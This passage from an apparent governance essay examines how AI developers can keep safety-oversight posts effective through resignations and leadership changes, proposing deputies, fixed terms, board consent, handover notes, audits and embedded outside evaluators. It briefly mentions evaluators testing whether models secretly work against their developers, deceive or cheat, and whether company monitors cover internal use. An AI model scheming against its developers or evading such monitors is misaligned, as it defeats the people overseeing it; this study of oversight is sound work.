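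That is a real advantage, but it mostly delays changes and makes them public. No board or regulator is publicly known to have stopped an AI developer from weakening a safety post. The first such case could come if OpenAI asks the two attorneys general to let it weaken its Safety and Security Committee.

The evidence suggests that writing a duty into a post helps it survive a resignation or a long vacancy when the company's leaders still want the work done, or do not care enough to abolish it. There is much less reason to think the duty would survive leaders who want it gone.

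A new chief executive would test a written safety role more than a new safety officer would, because the chief executive could choose the next officer and propose new rules. Altman has led OpenAI through every change in the table, apart from a few days in November 2023, and Dario Amodei has led Anthropic through all of its changes. Only Google DeepMind has had a lasting change of leadership, and outsiders cannot see what happened to its safety posts.

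## Designing oversight posts to withstand turnover

An AI developer can protect a safety post against resignations fairly easily, mostly by naming a deputy and documenting the work. Protecting the post against the company's own future leaders is harder, because someone outside management must be able to refuse them.

### A deputy, a default and a notice

A named deputy attends every review and automatically has all the officer's powers when the officer is away, so someone who knows the models is always available to decide. US federal agencies fill many vacancies this way, but Anthropic's policy doesn't provide a deputy for its Responsible Scaling Officer.

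A deputy also needs practice. If a developer decides on a model every six weeks and the officer hands over one decision in four, the deputy will make about two a year. Colleagues will then have seen the deputy refuse something before the officer leaves. The main drawback of this arrangement is that it takes up a second senior expert's time. It can also fail when it matters most, because two people who work closely together may resign over the same model.

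The framework needs a default for when neither the officeholder nor the deputy can act. It could block releases until someone fills the post, though no large developer is known to have such a rule. The rule can cause long delays, but these should be rare if there is a deputy.

Public notice of a vacancy, modeled on the ten-day rule for US airlines, makes it harder for a company to leave a post empty for months. The burden on the company would be small, mostly some embarrassment and a few questions from journalists.

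### Written reasons and handovers

Written reasons preserve part of what the officer knew and make a change in strictness easier to see. A useful memo records which evidence settled the decision, which objections the officer rejected, and what result would have changed the answer. A successor learns more from "I would have approved this at one success in 500" than from a record of the refusal alone.

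OpenAI's framework commits the company to documenting its Safety Advisory Group's decisions and the reasons for them. When Anthropic starts using a model internally between Risk Reports, the next report must discuss how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable. But that discussion gives the company's reasons, and a Responsible Scaling Officer who approved a model with serious doubts might leave no record of those doubts. Frank memos can also become evidence in a lawsuit, so lawyers may press the officer to write something bland.

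In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority's handbook requires banks and other large financial firms to take all reasonable steps to give new senior managers, when they start, the information they could reasonably expect to need. This includes unresolved or possible breaches of the rules and any concerns that regulators have raised. Firms must also have a handover policy and keep records of how they followed it.

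In its guidance, the regulator asks for judgment and opinion as well as facts and figures, and for a view of which issues to deal with first. The departing manager should contribute any relevant knowledge, for example in a handover note. The regulator accepts that this is sometimes impractical.

The duty falls on the firm, so it doesn't end when a manager leaves. To be safe, a firm has to collect the material before the manager goes.

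Such a rule would have helped in the invented case of Ruth Calder, the officer who suspected a wider flaw because all her testers' successful attacks came from one person working in another language. Her suspicion was an opinion, so no test report included it, but it belongs in a handover note. The rule would still depend on her realizing that the suspicion was worth writing down. A handover takes perhaps a few days of two people's time, and it can also pass on the predecessor's mistakes.

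### Fixed terms and outside consent

A fixed term protects an officer from having to please the chief executive to keep the job. At one decision every six weeks, an officer makes about 26 decisions in a three-year term. SAG's members serve only one year, so they are always within a year of needing reappointment.

A fixed term limits a company's ability to remove someone from an oversight post, but it doesn't prevent that person from leaving. All three of OpenAI's Heads of Preparedness moved to other work within a year, and a three-year term would not have stopped them if they had wanted to leave.

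On a committee, staggered terms also slow down a takeover. If a committee has six members with three-year terms, two of which end each January, a chief executive who arrives in March 2027 can replace two members in January 2028 and two more in January 2029. Choosing a majority therefore takes 22 months. It would take ten months if all six served one-year terms ending in January. The US Federal Reserve uses staggered terms of 14 years for its governors. Staggered terms also make a committee of poor members equally slow to improve.

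Requiring outside consent to removals, as EU law already does for a bank's head of risk, stops a chief executive from dismissing an officer who refuses to approve a model. Consent to appointments matters too, because the chief executive could otherwise wait for a strict officer to leave and choose a lenient one.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) must already approve the choice of external reviewers, who criticize Risk Reports, but the company has published no such rule for the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who approves the reports. Requiring the trustees' consent for the RSO as well would lengthen the search, and trustees with little background in AI safety might find it hard to tell a strict candidate from a merely confident one.

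### Internal audit and the three lines

In *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks From AI* (2023), the AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposes borrowing a structure that many banks use. Research and product teams, the first line, manage the risks they create. Risk and compliance specialists, the second line, advise and challenge those teams. Internal auditors, the third line, check whether the first two lines work and report to the board.

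An RSO who approves models and interprets the policy belongs mostly to the second line. If the RSO is also chief science officer, one person works in both the first and second lines, so the second line is a weaker check on the first.

In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), Schuett argues for the third line. Internal auditors could find practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks, and receive reports from whistleblowers. For succession, their main advantage is that they stay when the officer leaves. An auditor could compare the memos of two successive RSOs and tell the board if the second accepted weaker evidence.

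He also describes three limits of auditing: it adds friction, senior managers can capture the auditors, and its benefit depends on whether individual auditors can recognize a bad practice, which makes auditing itself dependent on key people.

The EU's Code of Practice divides responsibility in much the same way. Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out its policy, but the policy doesn't require the reviewers to be independent of the Responsible Scaling Officer or to report to the board.

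Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) applies ideas from auditing to outside evaluators who work inside a developer. They would try to verify or disprove specific safety claims and publish the results. This suits a post that changes hands, because the claim can stay the same when the holder leaves. For example, evaluators could test in 2028 whether the company's monitors still cover all internal use of its models, whoever is in charge by then.

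### Checks that do not depend on the post

Anthropic's yearly outside review of its procedures could reveal a Risk Report that the Responsible Scaling Officer never approved, or a missed quarterly update to the board. The review is relatively cheap, and reviewers need no access to dangerous information beyond the files.

If an oversight post falls vacant at a random time, Anthropic's next yearly review will be six months away on average. Anthropic's policy does not commit it to publishing the results, and a lenient Responsible Scaling Officer who completes the paperwork will pass. Anthropic could make the review more useful for succession by asking the reviewer to check the dates of any vacancy and whether a handover took place.

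The LTBT's trustees can request an external review of the substance of all or part of a Risk Report, in public or in private. Reviewers assess whether the reasoning is sound, explain where they disagree and recommend ways to reduce the risk. They must protect confidential information but are otherwise free to publish concerns about the report or about Anthropic's conduct during the review.

The trustees could request a review of the first Risk Report after every change of RSO. This would require no new power and would catch a fall in standards within months. But it would take staff time, and the criticism would usually come too late to affect the approval of that report.

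### Assessors inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only finished models could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development. An embedded team that stays while officers come and go could also tell the board what the previous officer accepted.

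Anthropic started with the testing organization METR, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified. This is an advance on earlier practice, since in June METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

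On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four groups. The table draws on the program's terms, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it studies | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
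| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; no payment from OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

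Under Transluce's terms, OpenAI approves the staff who come in, decides whether they get more access and can request redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But it will report which requests OpenAI declined, and it can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a board-level body that can halt a release. The SSC will also receive the full findings.

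The SSC therefore gains a source of evidence outside OpenAI's management, but the committee still has to act on what it learns. This source would be especially valuable after the company's safety leadership changes. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, sees early warning signs that the nonprofit is not exercising enough oversight.

Critics say the access is too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

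After the October dismissals, an approved list gives employees some protection, because OpenAI can hardly punish a conversation it has authorized. But an engineer who notices that a new safety lead has stopped asking hard questions may not be on the list.

EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained in early December that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, calling this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access and adding that discussions were continuing. Even by Chen's account, almost three weeks after OpenAI announced the program, the two sides had not settled what Apollo could see.

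The pilots are also too short to guard against turnover. At the rate used above, the six-week pilot covers about one release decision and the four-month pilot about three, so neither team is likely to see two officers at work. OpenAI and Transluce intend to arrange a fuller assessment in early 2027, but repeated studies would help more. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks. Repeating that exercise each year could allow comparisons of the same company under different officers.

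Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has strong social ties to AI companies and too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The last objection is hard to answer because Anthropic made its promise in an essay and a blog post, and version 3.4 of its policy contains no duty to embed anyone. Anthropic could therefore end the arrangement without revising the policy, but it would probably have to do so in public, and METR could publish its objections.

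Independent evaluation is also expensive. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, and that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation.

The embedded teams can expose a weak successor, but none of them has a published power to block a release. The company still needs someone in the oversight post who can block one.

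### A model clause and three tests

A developer could combine most of these measures in about 120 words:

> The company may not release a covered model or widen its internal use without the Safety Release Officer's approval. The officer serves a three-year term and may not manage research or product development. A deputy who meets the same conditions joins every review and has the officer's full powers whenever the officer is absent or the post is empty. The non-executive directors must consent before the company appoints, removes or declines to renew either person. If neither the officer nor the deputy can act, nobody may approve a model, but staff on duty may pause one. The officer and deputy must record reasons for each decision and leave their successors a written account of unresolved concerns. The company must announce any vacancy within ten days. It may change this clause only with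 the non-executive directors' consent and 90 days' public notice.

California's SB 53 would give the clause some legal force.

Suppose Ruth Calder holds this post and Tom Iyer is her deputy. Calder resigns on a Friday, five days before a planned release. Iyer immediately takes on the post's full powers, and he has seen the test results as they came in. Calder may leave without writing her account, and the company can't force her to, but her reasons for earlier decisions are on file.

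Under the clause, Iyer can still be less strict than Calder. If he accepts a result that she refused, he must record why. The directors can read his reasons but have no vote on the model. The clause also doesn't limit how long he can serve before a permanent officer is appointed. He has no deputy during that time, so his departure would stop every release. A 60-day deadline for proposing a permanent officer would help limit this period.

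In the second test, Calder refuses to approve a model on March 1, and two days later the chief executive asks the directors to let him dismiss her. She stays in office while they consider his request, and the model remains unreleased.

But the chief executive can get around this by putting Calder on paid leave during an "inquiry" into her conduct. Because she is then absent, Iyer has full powers and could approve the model that afternoon. The clause needs another sentence that treats a suspension as a removal and bars a deputy from reversing a refusal without new evidence. The clause also leaves the chief executive free to cut Calder's bonus, and it doesn't protect her if the directors agree with him.

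In the third test, the company wants to combine Calder's post with the job of head of research. The clause forbids this, whether the company promotes Calder or gives her post to the present head of research. But it allows what OpenAI did in July 2026, when OpenAI put the people who test its models under a research executive. Under that arrangement, Calder would keep her vote but would depend on evidence from staff whose manager wants the launch. The company could extend the ban to whoever manages the testers, though the testers might then hear about new models later.

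Management could also propose deleting the ban. It would have to persuade the non-executive directors and wait 90 days, which would give employees and journalists time to object. If the directors agree despite any objections, the ban is removed.

### Weak officers and urgent decisions

A chief executive could object that such a clause keeps weak officers in place and slows urgent decisions. If an officer is incompetent, the company has to convince its directors or keep the officer for up to three years.

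Directors can act within days when the evidence is clear, so an officer who misses meetings or misreads tests shouldn't last long. The clause works less well against an officer who approves everything. A chief executive has little reason to remove that person, and under the wording above the directors can only consent to a removal that management proposes. A lenient officer could therefore serve a full three-year term and make all 26 of its decisions. The directors also need the power to remove an officer on their own initiative.

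The objection about urgency is weaker. The clause lets staff on duty stop a model without asking anyone. If a new version fixes a dangerous flaw in the one customers are using, the officer or the deputy can approve it the same day, so the clause causes a long delay only if both are unavailable. Even then, the company can restrict the old version while it waits.

The 90-day notice period is harder to defend because it can delay improvements. According to Anthropic's version history and the policy itself, five versions took effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026, with at most 43 days between consecutive versions. One of them gave the LTBT its power to request external reviews, which a 90-day wait for every change would have delayed. The notice period should therefore cover only the clause that protects the post, so that tests and thresholds are easier to revise. Even then, a company that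 discovered the paid-leave loophole would have to wait three months to close it. The company could let the directors waive the notice for changes that strengthen the post, but management would then have a reason to present every change as strengthening it.
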